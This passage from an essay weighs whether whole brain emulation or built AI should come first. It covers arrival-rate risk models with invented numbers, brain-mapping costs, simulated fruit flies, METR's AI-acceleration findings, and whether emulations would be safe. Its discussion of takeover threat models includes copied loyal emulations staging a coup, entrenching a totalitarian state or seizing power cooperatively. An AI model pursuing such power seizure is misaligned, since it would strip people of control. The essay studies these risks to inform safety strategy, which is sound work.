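Emulation could also make the second transition worse. Salamon warns that competition between emulations could erode human values, and that many copies of one person could cooperate to seize power. A slower takeoff gives people more time to respond, but it also makes several rival powers more likely to emerge, with nobody able to enforce rules on all of them. Those rivals might then race to build the more powerful AI.

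Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants expected emulation to allow a safer route to general AI. The poll is useful as history, but it long predates today's language models.

### Eth's case for emulation first

In a 2017 paper, Eth accepts that there would be a second transition but still argues for emulation first. Eth thinks the shift from emulations to AI built from the ground up would probably be much more dangerous than the arrival of emulations, so the effect of emulations on that shift matters most. If it is extremely hard to give an AI human values, the most capable and trustworthy people should work on the problem, and emulation could supply copies of them. If even a team of these copies could not do it safely, ordinary humans would be less likely to succeed.

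Emulations might also help an AI learn what people value. In some proposals, an AI learns by watching people and getting their feedback, but a person can give only a limited amount of feedback in a day. An emulation running a thousand times faster could give almost three years' worth in the same time. Another proposal connects an AI directly to a human brain so that the AI carries out the person's wishes. Eth points out that this would be easier with a virtual brain, and that a biological brain might be too slow to keep up with rival AI systems.

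The case is weaker if companies decide whom to copy. Eth hopes that public debate would favour unusually ethical people, at least at first. But in Hanson's picture of an economy run by emulations, employers copy whichever workers make the most money. Those workers would probably be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people, which would help with AI safety. But they would also live in a more competitive economy, where a company might see safeguards as optional. Even a careful worker could still build something dangerous for a reckless employer.

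Eth supports speeding up emulation only if the effort makes emulation more likely to arrive first without also making brain-like AI more likely to do so. Eth, following Bostrom, ranks brain-like AI as the most dangerous of the three routes because it would be messy like a brain but might lack compassion and other human safeguards. Eth's graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain is J-shaped, with AI built from the ground up fairly low on the left, brain-like AI at the bottom, and emulation at the top right. Research that moves the world only part of the way from ground-up AI to emulation could therefore make it less safe.

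### Enhancing human intelligence first

A similar argument supports making biological people smarter before anybody builds superintelligence. Like emulation, this would leave the dangerous transition still to come but might put more capable people in charge of it. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, have proposed a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the eventual transition.

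One objection to cognitive enhancement is that smarter people would also build AI sooner. Bostrom argued in 2014 that if enhancement sped up everything equally, people would have less time to prepare but would do just as much preparation, so nothing important would change. He thought enhancement would probably help safety research more than AI research, because controlling a superintelligence depends on foresight and theoretical insight, while building one depends more on trial and error. Smarter societies might also see sooner that the problem was serious.

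The first of these reasons has become less convincing. A lot of safety research now consists of experiments on language models, which require time and computing power as well as insight. Genetic enhancement is also slow. Even if the science were ready, the children would need around two decades to grow up, so the plan makes sense only alongside a very long halt to AI. Emulation would involve less of this delay because a copy of an adult researcher would not need to grow up, but someone would first have to learn how to make one.

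### Bostrom's conditions for favouring emulation

Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but he was unsure whether it would reduce the total once he added the second. *Superintelligence 27* lists the beliefs that make promoting emulation more attractive on his view:

- Humans are unlikely to solve the control problem for AI by themselves.
- Brain-like AI, a second transition and a world of several rival powers are not especially worrying.
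- Emulation and AI will arrive close together if nobody intervenes.
- Superintelligence should arrive neither very early nor very late.

Help from emulations seems more valuable to people who doubt that ordinary researchers can make AI safe. Somebody who thinks those researchers have a good chance has less reason to accept an extra transition for the sake of better ones.

Funders can usually change an arrival date only slightly, so they can change which technology comes first only when the two would arrive at nearly the same time. If AI is 30 years ahead of emulation, bringing emulation forward by three years does not change the order. If emulation is 30 years ahead, it will arrive first anyway, and Bostrom thought that hurrying it would be counterproductive because it would leave less time to prepare.

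But close timing also weakens the case that the second transition would be mild. Emulations need time to become cheap, fast and numerous, and the leading project needs time to use them. If AI arrives a year after the first emulation, the push for emulation may have changed little besides the order. The case for promoting emulation would be strongest if the two technologies were close enough for a push to change which came first, but AI then arrived much later, perhaps because emulated people persuaded everyone to delay the more powerful AI.

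Somebody who wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would presumably work directly on AI, while somebody who wanted it as late as possible would have little reason to create fast researchers who could build it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Bostrom's conditions do not say how much difference a push would make. A simple model gives some idea, as long as nobody mistakes its numbers for estimates. Suppose each route $i$ has a constant yearly arrival rate $a_i$. A rate of 0.10 means an average wait of ten years if no other route gets there first. Let $R_i$ be the total risk of existential catastrophe if route $i$ arrives first, including any later transition. The overall risk is the average of these, weighted by the arrival rates:

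$$R = \frac{\sum_i a_i R_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

All the numbers below are invented. The risk for emulation is the 11.8 percent from the earlier example, which combines a 2 percent risk in the first transition with a 10 percent risk in the second. Brain-like AI has the highest risk, as in Eth's ranking.

| Route | Arrival rate per year | Chance of arriving first | Risk if first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled learning | 0.10 | 82.0% | 20% |
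| Brain-like AI | 0.02 | 16.4% | 40% |
| Emulation | 0.002 | 1.6% | 11.8% |

The overall risk is 23.1 percent. Doubling emulation's rate lowers it only to 23.0 percent, because emulation would still have just a 3.2 percent chance of arriving first. Raising the rate tenfold lowers the risk to 21.7 percent. On these numbers, emulation is by far the safest route, but it is so far behind that an ordinary increase in funding would reduce the overall risk very little.

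Spillover could easily cancel even that small benefit. Salamon's talk names three main inputs to emulation, which are computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three also speed up brain-like AI. Suppose each unit added to emulation's rate also adds $k$ units to the rate for brain-like AI. The effort helps only if the average risk of what it adds is lower than the overall risk:

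$$\frac{R_{\text{emulation}} + k\,R_{\text{brain-like}}}{1+k} < R$$

This is the same as

$$R - R_{\text{emulation}} > k\,(R_{\text{brain-like}} - R)$$

The left-hand side is what the world gains from each extra unit of emulation, and the right-hand side is what it loses from the spillover. With the numbers in the table, the effort helps only if $k$ is below 0.67.

A $k$ of 0.67 allows less spillover than it may seem to, because brain-like AI starts with a rate ten times as high as emulation's. Doubling emulation's rate adds 0.002 a year. At that $k$, the rate for brain-like AI rises from 0.02 to a little over 0.021, an increase of less than 7 percent. So a programme that doubled the rate of emulation would do no good if it also sped up brain-like AI by 7 percent. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay, takes a much more pessimistic view of the spillover,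 arguing that emulation research does harm until it completely succeeds.

The threshold for $k$ changes a lot with the assumed risks. If brain-like AI carries a 30 percent risk instead of 40 percent, the effort helps as long as $k$ is below about 1.1. If the second transition is no safer than going straight to AI, so that emulation's total risk is 21.6 percent, the effort helps only if $k$ is below about 0.1. Anyone who doubts that emulations would make the later transition safer should therefore be very wary of spillover, even if emulations themselves seem harmless.

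### Preparation time, correlated progress and fixed lags

The model leaves out preparation time, so each route carries the same risk whether it arrives next year or in 2060. Doubling the arrival rate of scaled learning reduces the overall risk to 21.7 percent, because scaled learning is safer than brain-like AI and becomes more likely to arrive first. But it also shortens the average wait for the first general intelligence from about eight years to four and a half. If safety researchers needed those years, the faster arrival could easily add more risk to scaled learning than the change in order removes. The same applies to speeding up emulation.

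The model also treats the routes as independent, but one advance in neuroscience could help both emulation and brain-like AI, so they might arrive close together. Eth uses this to argue for developing nanoscale brain probes, even though they would help brain-like AI too. Suppose brain-like AI is due in 2050, emulation in 2052 and scaled learning in 2070. If better probes bring emulation forward by six years and brain-like AI by three, emulation arrives in 2046, one year before brain-like AI. Speeding up brain-like AI does no harm to the order here, because it would have arrived before scaled learning anyway. The argument is sound for those dates, but it does not help much if scaled learning is due in 2030, because the probes would then make no difference to which route came first.

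Constant rates also leave out fixed lags. They give emulation a small chance of arriving this year, even though some of the necessary steps must happen in sequence. For example, researchers would have to test their methods on animals before scanning a person, and even a superintelligence would have to wait for cultured neurons to mature. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that emulation would arrive roughly a year or more after general AI, even with that AI's help. In that case, emulations could still help with the step to superintelligence, but only if people paused AI development long enough to make them.

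The memo has its own small model of this. Suppose a halt to AI development has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, and emulations take $T$ months to build. Finishing them $\Delta$ months sooner raises the chance that they arrive before the collapse by about

$$h\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

The speed-up helps most when the halt lasts $T$ months on average. If the halt is much shorter, emulations arrive too late even with the speed-up, and if it is much longer, they arrive in time without it. The memo takes $T$ as 12 months and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before general AI arrives would make emulations arrive about 0.3 months sooner. Even if the halt lasts 12 months on average, the most favourable case, this raises the chance of having emulations in time by less than one percentage point.

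## How far apart the routes are

Scaled learning is well ahead of emulation, probably by more than a decade. The timing of brain-like AI is much harder to estimate because it depends on discoveries that could come next year or never. The evidence is uneven. Most estimates for emulation come from one 2025 report and people connected with it, while a few companies hold the best data on scaled learning and publish only part of it.

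### Recording and mapping brains

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and they doubt that the total exceeds 5,000 even with neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software included. A short companion to their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. Flourish raised as much as that annual figure in a single funding round, though the estimate may be several times too low, depending on what one counts.

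The main shortage is data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. They had no human wiring diagram, so they extrapolated one from an MRI scan of an author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. Schons, who led the 2025 report, still calls it the closest thing yet to a true model of a human brain in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

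Recording activity is harder than mapping wiring. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture roughly half of its 300 or so neurons for a few minutes while the worm is held still. When it crawls, they capture less than a third. In mice, optical methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, which makes 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion readings a second and a human brain 17.2 trillion.

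Zanichelli and colleagues say recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, it would cover a mouse brain in about 24 years and a human brain in about 50. These estimates may be optimistic, because light does not travel far through brain tissue and electrodes damage it. Researchers therefore hope to infer what neurons do from their wiring and molecules, which can be studied in dead brains. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

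Wiring diagrams have become much cheaper. The figures below come from Schons's essay, except the last, which is the 2025 summary's $100 billion budget for a human map divided by the number of neurons.

| Wiring diagram | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| First worm, 1986 | about $16,500 |
| Recent small animals, such as flies | about $100 |
| Rodents, for proofreading alone | about $1,000 |
| Needed for a $1 billion mouse map | $10 |
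| Needed for a $1 billion human map | $0.01 |
| Needed for a $100 billion human map | about $1 |

The cost took almost 40 years to fall from $16,500 to $100, halving about every five years. At that pace, the cost of proofreading a mouse neuron would take more than 30 years to fall from $1,000 to $10. A mouse connectome in the 2030s therefore requires the cost to fall much faster than it has so far.

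Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly brain, or one of similar size, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also estimated three to eight years for small animals, and "a few decades" for humans. But one of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

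Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. Safety arguments for emulation usually involve copying particular people whom others have reason to trust, which would probably take longer still.

### Two results with fruit flies

In early 2026, the startup Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself when virtual dust collects on it, and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company said it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes a more modest claim.

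The simulated brain is an existing model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, built from a fly's connectome. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if it reaches a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns what the virtual body touches and tastes into activity in the corresponding sensory neurons and updates the brain. It then reads a few neurons that carry commands to the body. For example, two control steering and another sets the forward speed.

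A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. The simulated fly's leg movements come from separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, and Eon's team chose by hand how strongly the brain's signals affect them. The team also connected a model of the visual system, but it has little influence on behaviour so far. A lot of what looks lifelike in the video therefore comes from outside the connectome. Still, the original brain model had already reproduced some of the neural activity behind feeding and grooming using only the wiring and very simple neurons.

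In September 2026, an international consortium published better wiring data, a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It covers the brain, the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) and the intact neck connecting them. Modellers can now trace a command from the brain towards the legs, a path that Eon's model skips.

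Neither result reproduces learning. The map shows one animal's connections at one moment, and Eon says that plasticity, learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing from its model. A real fly can learn to avoid a smell that is repeatedly paired with something unpleasant, but a model with fixed connections cannot. This matters for the safety argument because a copied researcher who could not form new memories would be useless for any problem that took more than a few minutes.

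### What a human emulation would still need

The 2026 memo that estimated an early emulation would need about 20,000 chips divides the remaining work into scanning a brain and finding the rules by which its neurons operate and change. Copying anyone would require both, since even a perfect scan would be useless without the rules.

Scanning a human brain looks more like an enormous industrial job than a scientific mystery. The memo estimates that doing it with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. The alternative is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a gel until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. One current method images 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, a human brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take some 900,000 microscope-years.

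Faster microscopes could cut this to about 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion, but their resolution is still too low. Finishing in one year would require 16,000 of them and 1,500 to 4,000 workers, or equivalent robots.

The rules are the more uncertain part. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, but they know much less about how connections strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over hours and days. The microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to examine the same synapse twice. According to the memo, an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. One with slightly wrong rules might run for longer, but with altered emotions, learning and personality.

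One way to find the rules is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and preserve them at different times to see what has changed. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but it does not establish how many would be enough. Detailed computer simulations of synapses might replace some of these measurements, but they currently cost far more per measurement.

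The memo also estimates how long even a superintelligence would have to wait for certain steps. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature. Researchers would then test the rules and the scanning method on a mouse, because a human brain would be lost for nothing if its scan missed an important molecule. Preparing the human tissue would take at least several more weeks. If everything worked the first time and somebody had spent around $10 billion on equipment, the whole process might take six months, but the memo's more realistic estimate is more than a year.

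Running the emulation would also be expensive. By the memo's estimate, it would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, mostly because the state of all the synapses takes petabytes of memory and each chip holds only 80 gigabytes. At $40,000 an hour and one to five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

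### Where the memo could be wrong

More chips could probably raise the memo's speed limit. The model has to update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, which at ten times human speed leaves 10 microseconds per update. With 20,000 chips, the neuron calculations alone take about 11 microseconds. With 40,000, each chip would handle half as many neurons and the calculations would take about 5.5 microseconds, leaving some time for communication. So five times human speed is roughly what 20,000 chips can achieve, and a government that cared enough could probably buy more speed. The more basic obstacle comes at around a hundred times human speed, when a single message across the network would use up all the time available for an update. Hanson's thousandfold speed-up would therefore still require very different hardware.

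The memo's 20,000 chips would fall to about 5,600 if each had 288 gigabytes of memory, like those in the 2025 report's estimate for a mouse, although each would cost more and have more neurons to process. The memo also assumes quite detailed neurons and synapses. It cites another estimate, for the brain's mental work rather than its biology, that is about a thousand times lower. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation could leave out. The memo's estimate could also easily be too low, since Schons warns that accurate models might need hundreds of kinds of molecular label.

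The memo's timetable depends on there being no fundamentally better way to scan a brain. Its author admits not trying very hard to think of one, and relies mainly on the difficulty of getting petabytes of data out of living tissue without damaging it. The assumption seems a reasonable guess for the next few years, but it is less convincing as a limit on what a superintelligence could invent. Eth's nanoscale probes are one candidate for a better method.

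I would be wrong to treat these figures as independent of the 2025 report, because the memo takes much of its data from there.

The author also wrote it with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which produced most of the appendices containing the detailed costs. The estimate of a year or so after general AI seems more likely to be too short than too long. For example, checking that an emulation stays sane for a year of its own time would take about ten weeks at five times human speed, and researchers would probably want to repeat the test.

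### The pace of scaled learning

The memo forecasts general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If scaled learning produces it in five to ten years, that would be roughly 11 to 18 years before Schons's date for a human emulation. Evidence from November 2026 suggests that this lead may be growing.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1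 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration by helping with the research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

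A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic got the same one-off boost at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025. If this explanation is right, the recent change is little evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR does think other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the two accounts partly overlap.

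The second set of figures concerns next-token prediction loss, which OpenAI published for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Loss may have fallen quickly in those few months because OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the fall in loss would slow again once the backlog was gone. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) adds that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of what they do in practice. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring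 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that capability indexes do not show the same break. To explain the mismatch, METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

A sevenfold acceleration in general ability is therefore very unlikely. A smaller acceleration, between 1.4 and 2 times, seems plausible and would still matter. If general AI were eight years away at the old pace, doubling the pace would cut that to four. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls the findings a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought.

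### Why brain-like AI is hard to date

Emulation has a series of visible steps, and a human brain is very unlikely to be emulated before a mouse brain. Brain-like AI has no such series, because its builders need to discover how the cortex learns and how to supply it with suitable rewards, and nobody can say what fraction of a discovery they have made. A falling price per neuron mapped does not help much to predict when they will succeed, because they might need to map only a small piece of cortex, or might have a complete map and still not understand it. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm C. elegans since 1986 without getting a good working model of the worm.

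The available guesses are far apart. Flourish's reported target is five years, though a company raising money has reasons to sound confident. The memo assumes a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a fundamental insight that AI research is missing, and calls even that generous. If that chance stays constant, the average wait is about 45 years. The two guesses measure slightly different things, since an insight would still have to be turned into a finished system, but the gap between them gives some idea of how uncertain the timing is.

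Brain-like AI might arrive with little warning, especially if there is a hardware overhang. A private company would have no obligation to announce how close it was. The timing probably depends on progress in scaled learning, because AI systems that can do research could read the neuroscience literature and test thousands of candidate learning rules. Brain-like AI might then follow soon after scaled learning produced good automated researchers, even if human neuroscientists were decades from finding the right one.

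### Whether AI is narrowing the gap

AI has already made brain mapping much cheaper. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons says that PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, cuts proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would reduce the report's proofreading estimate to roughly $90–260 million. It would also lower the cost of proofreading a rodent neuron from $1,000 to about $12.50, close to the target for a billion-dollar map.

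But the total cost of the mouse map would fall only by a factor of 25 to 38, because imaging would cost as much as before. After that, even free proofreading would at most halve the remaining cost. Any further large saving has to come from the microscopes and the chemistry, where expansion microscopy and E11 Bio's coloured protein labels may help. Even with AI, the recent male fly map still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron.

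No comparable saving is in sight for recording living brains. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps, many of which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. Scaled learning has fewer such delays, since much of its research is writing code and running experiments on computers. So before general AI arrives, AI probably speeds up its own development more than it speeds up emulation.

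After the first route produces general AI, the gap could shrink very quickly. Suppose scaled learning gets there in 2032 and emulation would otherwise have arrived in 2048. On the memo's timetable, that AI's help and enough money could bring emulation forward to 2033 or 2034, cutting the gap from 16 years to one or two. But scaled learning would still have come first, and a funder could not have changed the order by giving emulation a little more money, because emulation would be close behind only with the help of the AI it was supposed to precede.

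## Whether emulated people would be safer than built AI

Hurrying emulation makes sense only if emulated people would be safer than built AI, meaning any system that developers design or train without copying a particular person. *Superintelligence 27* lists three reasons Bostrom considered for thinking they would be, though he had doubts about all of them: people already know how human minds perform, an emulation would inherit human motives, and takeoff might be slower.

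### Knowing how human minds perform

Salamon calls emulations a relatively known quantity. Employers know roughly how much a clever person can learn in a year, and courts know a good deal about what tempts people to lie. Salamon thinks people could therefore prepare many of the safeguards before the technology arrived. For example, a government could decide years ahead who may make copies and how to screen candidates.

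This advantage depends on how accurate the copy is. Eth expects minor mistakes to be tolerable because the brain is resilient to small disturbances. The 2026 memo that estimated the cost of an early emulation suggests that only some of the brain's mechanisms are this resilient. Moment-to-moment signalling looks robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The brain's learning rules look more delicate. SSRIs (a common type of antidepressant) alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory, and a tiny genetic difference in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore seem normal in its first conversation but go wrong over the following weeks. According to the memo, it is quite possible that uploading someone would produce a person who was effectively drunk or insane.

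Deliberate changes to emulations would be a bigger problem than mistakes. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how operators might alter the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes, then run the altered copies and delete the failures. He expects most alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive, and operators could immediately copy the improved versions. Nobody would know how such a mind behaves over the long run. An alteration that improved concentration by weakening guilt would pass a productivity test.

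Eth replies that emulations would be careful about modifying themselves because they would not want to become agents they disapprove of. This is reassuring about emulations who are free to refuse modification, but Shulman expects fierce competition to force the adoption of alterations that raise output, even if they also raise the risk of insanity or changed values. A ban on modification would avoid this problem but would also rule out the smarter-than-human emulations that were supposed to make the second transition easier to control.

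### Inheriting human motives

Anyone who builds an AI from scratch has to work out how to specify or teach values such as fairness and happiness, whereas an emulation of a fair person would be fair without anyone having to define fairness. Eth thinks this would make a correctly built emulation generally safe even without much safety research.

The obvious objection is that people are often cruel. *Superintelligence 27* questions whether human nature is a desirable template, and *3. Uploading* argues that uploads would not be aligned with humanity or with each other, because "humans are not aligned to other humans". Most people behave decently most of the time, but they live among others of similar power who can punish them. In the discussion of *A world of competing human emulations*, one participant argues that big differences in power have tended to lead to abuse throughout history, and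 that uploading would allow bigger differences than ever before. Another replies that people would put a massive amount of work into a plan once uploading looked practical. They probably would, but the plan would be much less reassuring if one project achieved uploading suddenly and had no need to follow it.

Copying would also remove one of the usual limits on a tyrant, his need for the cooperation of thousands of officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse. If he could copy one loyal officer ten thousand times, he would need only that officer's cooperation.

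Eth's answer is to choose unusually ethical people, but the first candidates may end up being selected for reasons unrelated to their ethics. Early scanning would probably kill the person, which would put off most of the population and favour those with unusual views about risk or survival. Hanson (1994) suggests in *If Uploads Come First* that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of revival.

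It is also unclear how exact a copy must be before it has the original's conscience. *Superintelligence 27* raises the possibility that copying human values takes more accuracy than making a worker who can earn money. Suppose a company sells the services of an emulated contract lawyer. Customers would soon complain about badly drafted contracts, so the company would fix the errors in the emulation that caused them. But customers might never notice that the lawyer no longer felt remorse. The company could then stop improving the emulation once its services would sell, even if it was not yet trustworthy.

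### Who gets copied

Hanson also uses the example of a contract lawyer who does not mind whether more copies of herself exist. Suppose somebody offers to lend a new copy the money for its computer. She agrees if she thinks the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. She can keep agreeing as long as contract lawyers earn more than the minimum needed for both. Wages therefore fall towards the lowest that any lawyer willing to be copied will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers end up as copies of her.

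Hanson expects the same process to change the values of the whole population without anyone editing a brain. The values of a few early uploads would soon dominate: those who were capable, valued life even when it was hard, and would work for the lowest pay. Investors could speed this up by looking for people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay their loans. He also expects selection to favour those who see the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk.

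Emulated people might not be especially dangerous. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, predicts that most wages would go to copies of about a thousand people, who would tend to be smart, conscientious and agreeable. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that employers would choose the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If so, he argues, most of Hanson's detailed predictions are wrong, because they rely on what ordinary people do. This objection also weakens the claim that we know how emulations would behave, because psychologists have studied ordinary people, and a thousand extreme individuals might behave quite differently, especially in a world made up largely of their own copies. Obedient workers would also follow an employer's harmful orders.

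Shulman thinks the selection would go further and produce superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An operator could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Superorganisms would have this advantage because the method works only if the copies accept deletion. In war, a superorganism could accept losing 90 percent of its members to win, because it could soon replace them.

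Loyal copies could also make a single world power much easier to establish and maintain. Shulman imagines a police force with one copy for every other resident. A fresh copy from the same saved state would replace each officer after a short period of work, before the officer's views could change. Such a force could ban weapons of mass destruction and protect a liberal constitution, or it could make a totalitarian state permanent. Two rival states could also use mixed teams of copies to inspect each other, resetting the inspectors regularly so that they could not take secrets home. Shulman therefore thinks superorganisms raise the risk of a world government with terrible values but lower the risk from unrestrained competition. He advises selecting, testing and cultivating the early emulations carefully, since their characters might persist for a very long time.

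Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He points out that strong loyalty has usually worked in small groups, such as teams or firms, and much less well across nations. Copies adapt to their different jobs, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. If all copies restart from one standard version, the group will do each job worse than specialists would and will innovate less. Property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains from cooperation more cheaply. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than ours.

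This is a good reply to the prediction that superorganisms would take over the whole economy. It is less reassuring about safety, because staging a coup takes far fewer copies than running an economy. A few thousand perfectly loyal copies in an army's command posts might be enough, even if they were mediocre at everything else.

### Whether takeoff would be slower

Bostrom considered two reasons why emulations might lead to a slower takeoff. Emulations might use computing power inefficiently, which would leave less hardware overhang, or they might be faster and more numerous than people without being much smarter. Eth adds that the first emulation would join a world with seven billion human-level minds, none of which had managed to take it over. People would probably have time to stop a dangerous emulation, whereas the first AI built from the ground up might be far more capable than any human.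 However, a lack of cooperation is part of the reason no person has taken over the world, and identical copies of an emulation might cooperate.

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group behind *Superintelligence 27*, doubts that an emulation transition would be slower, because she sees an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. Hanson's comparison of uploading to porting software shows how this could happen. A programmer can port a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how it works, but a port with one vital error may not run at all. Similarly, Hanson expects brain models that get an important detail wrong, such as the hormonal control of emotions, to go mad or attempt suicide. A project might therefore have nothing useful until it corrected the last serious error, at which point it would have a trained adult worker that it could copy.

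Built AI has given more warning than emulation would, since companies sold weak language models for years before they had strong ones. Emulation would give a different kind of warning, because outsiders could see researchers move from emulating fly brains to emulating mouse brains, but they might still be surprised by how quickly a working human emulation could be copied.

The safety of emulation would depend mainly on how much computing power was available. If each copy needed thousands of chips, the first emulation would be expensive and have little effect for some time. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it happens sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. In 1994, Hanson made a similar argument for speeding up uploading. By the same reasoning, the year or so after general AI would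 be a bad time for emulation to arrive, because the AI could help its owners reduce the number of chips each copy needed, although emulations would hardly be the main worry by then.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think, though less firmly, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. The first working model could then run many different people already scanned, which should make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

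Another concern is theft, because an emulation is a program, and anyone who steals the file and has enough computing power can run the person. Hanson warns that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might torture millions of copies into working as slaves. Eckersley and Sandberg judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time, and much more likely to destabilise world politics if that time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour developing emulation openly, with free software, if computers can be kept secure, but think openness may be more dangerous if computers are deeply insecure. A funder who wanted emulation to be safe might therefore do better to spend some of the money on computer security than on microscopes.

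### Eth's J-shaped curve

Eth combines several of these considerations in a J-shaped graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain, with brain-like AI at the bottom. The shape follows from two premises: brain-like designs are messier, which makes it harder to give them chosen values, and a system inherits human values only if it resembles the brain very closely.

Eth drew the curve from argument, without data or an equation. A simple formula with the same shape is

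$$S(x) = a - bx + cx^n$$

where $x$ runs from 0 for no likeness to 1 for an exact copy. The number $b$ is the safety lost to messiness, $c$ is the safety gained from a full set of human values, and $n$ sets how late that gain comes. With the invented values $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.3$, $c = 0.6$ and $n = 10$, safety starts at 0.4, falls to about 0.2 when $x$ is near 0.7, and ends at 0.7.

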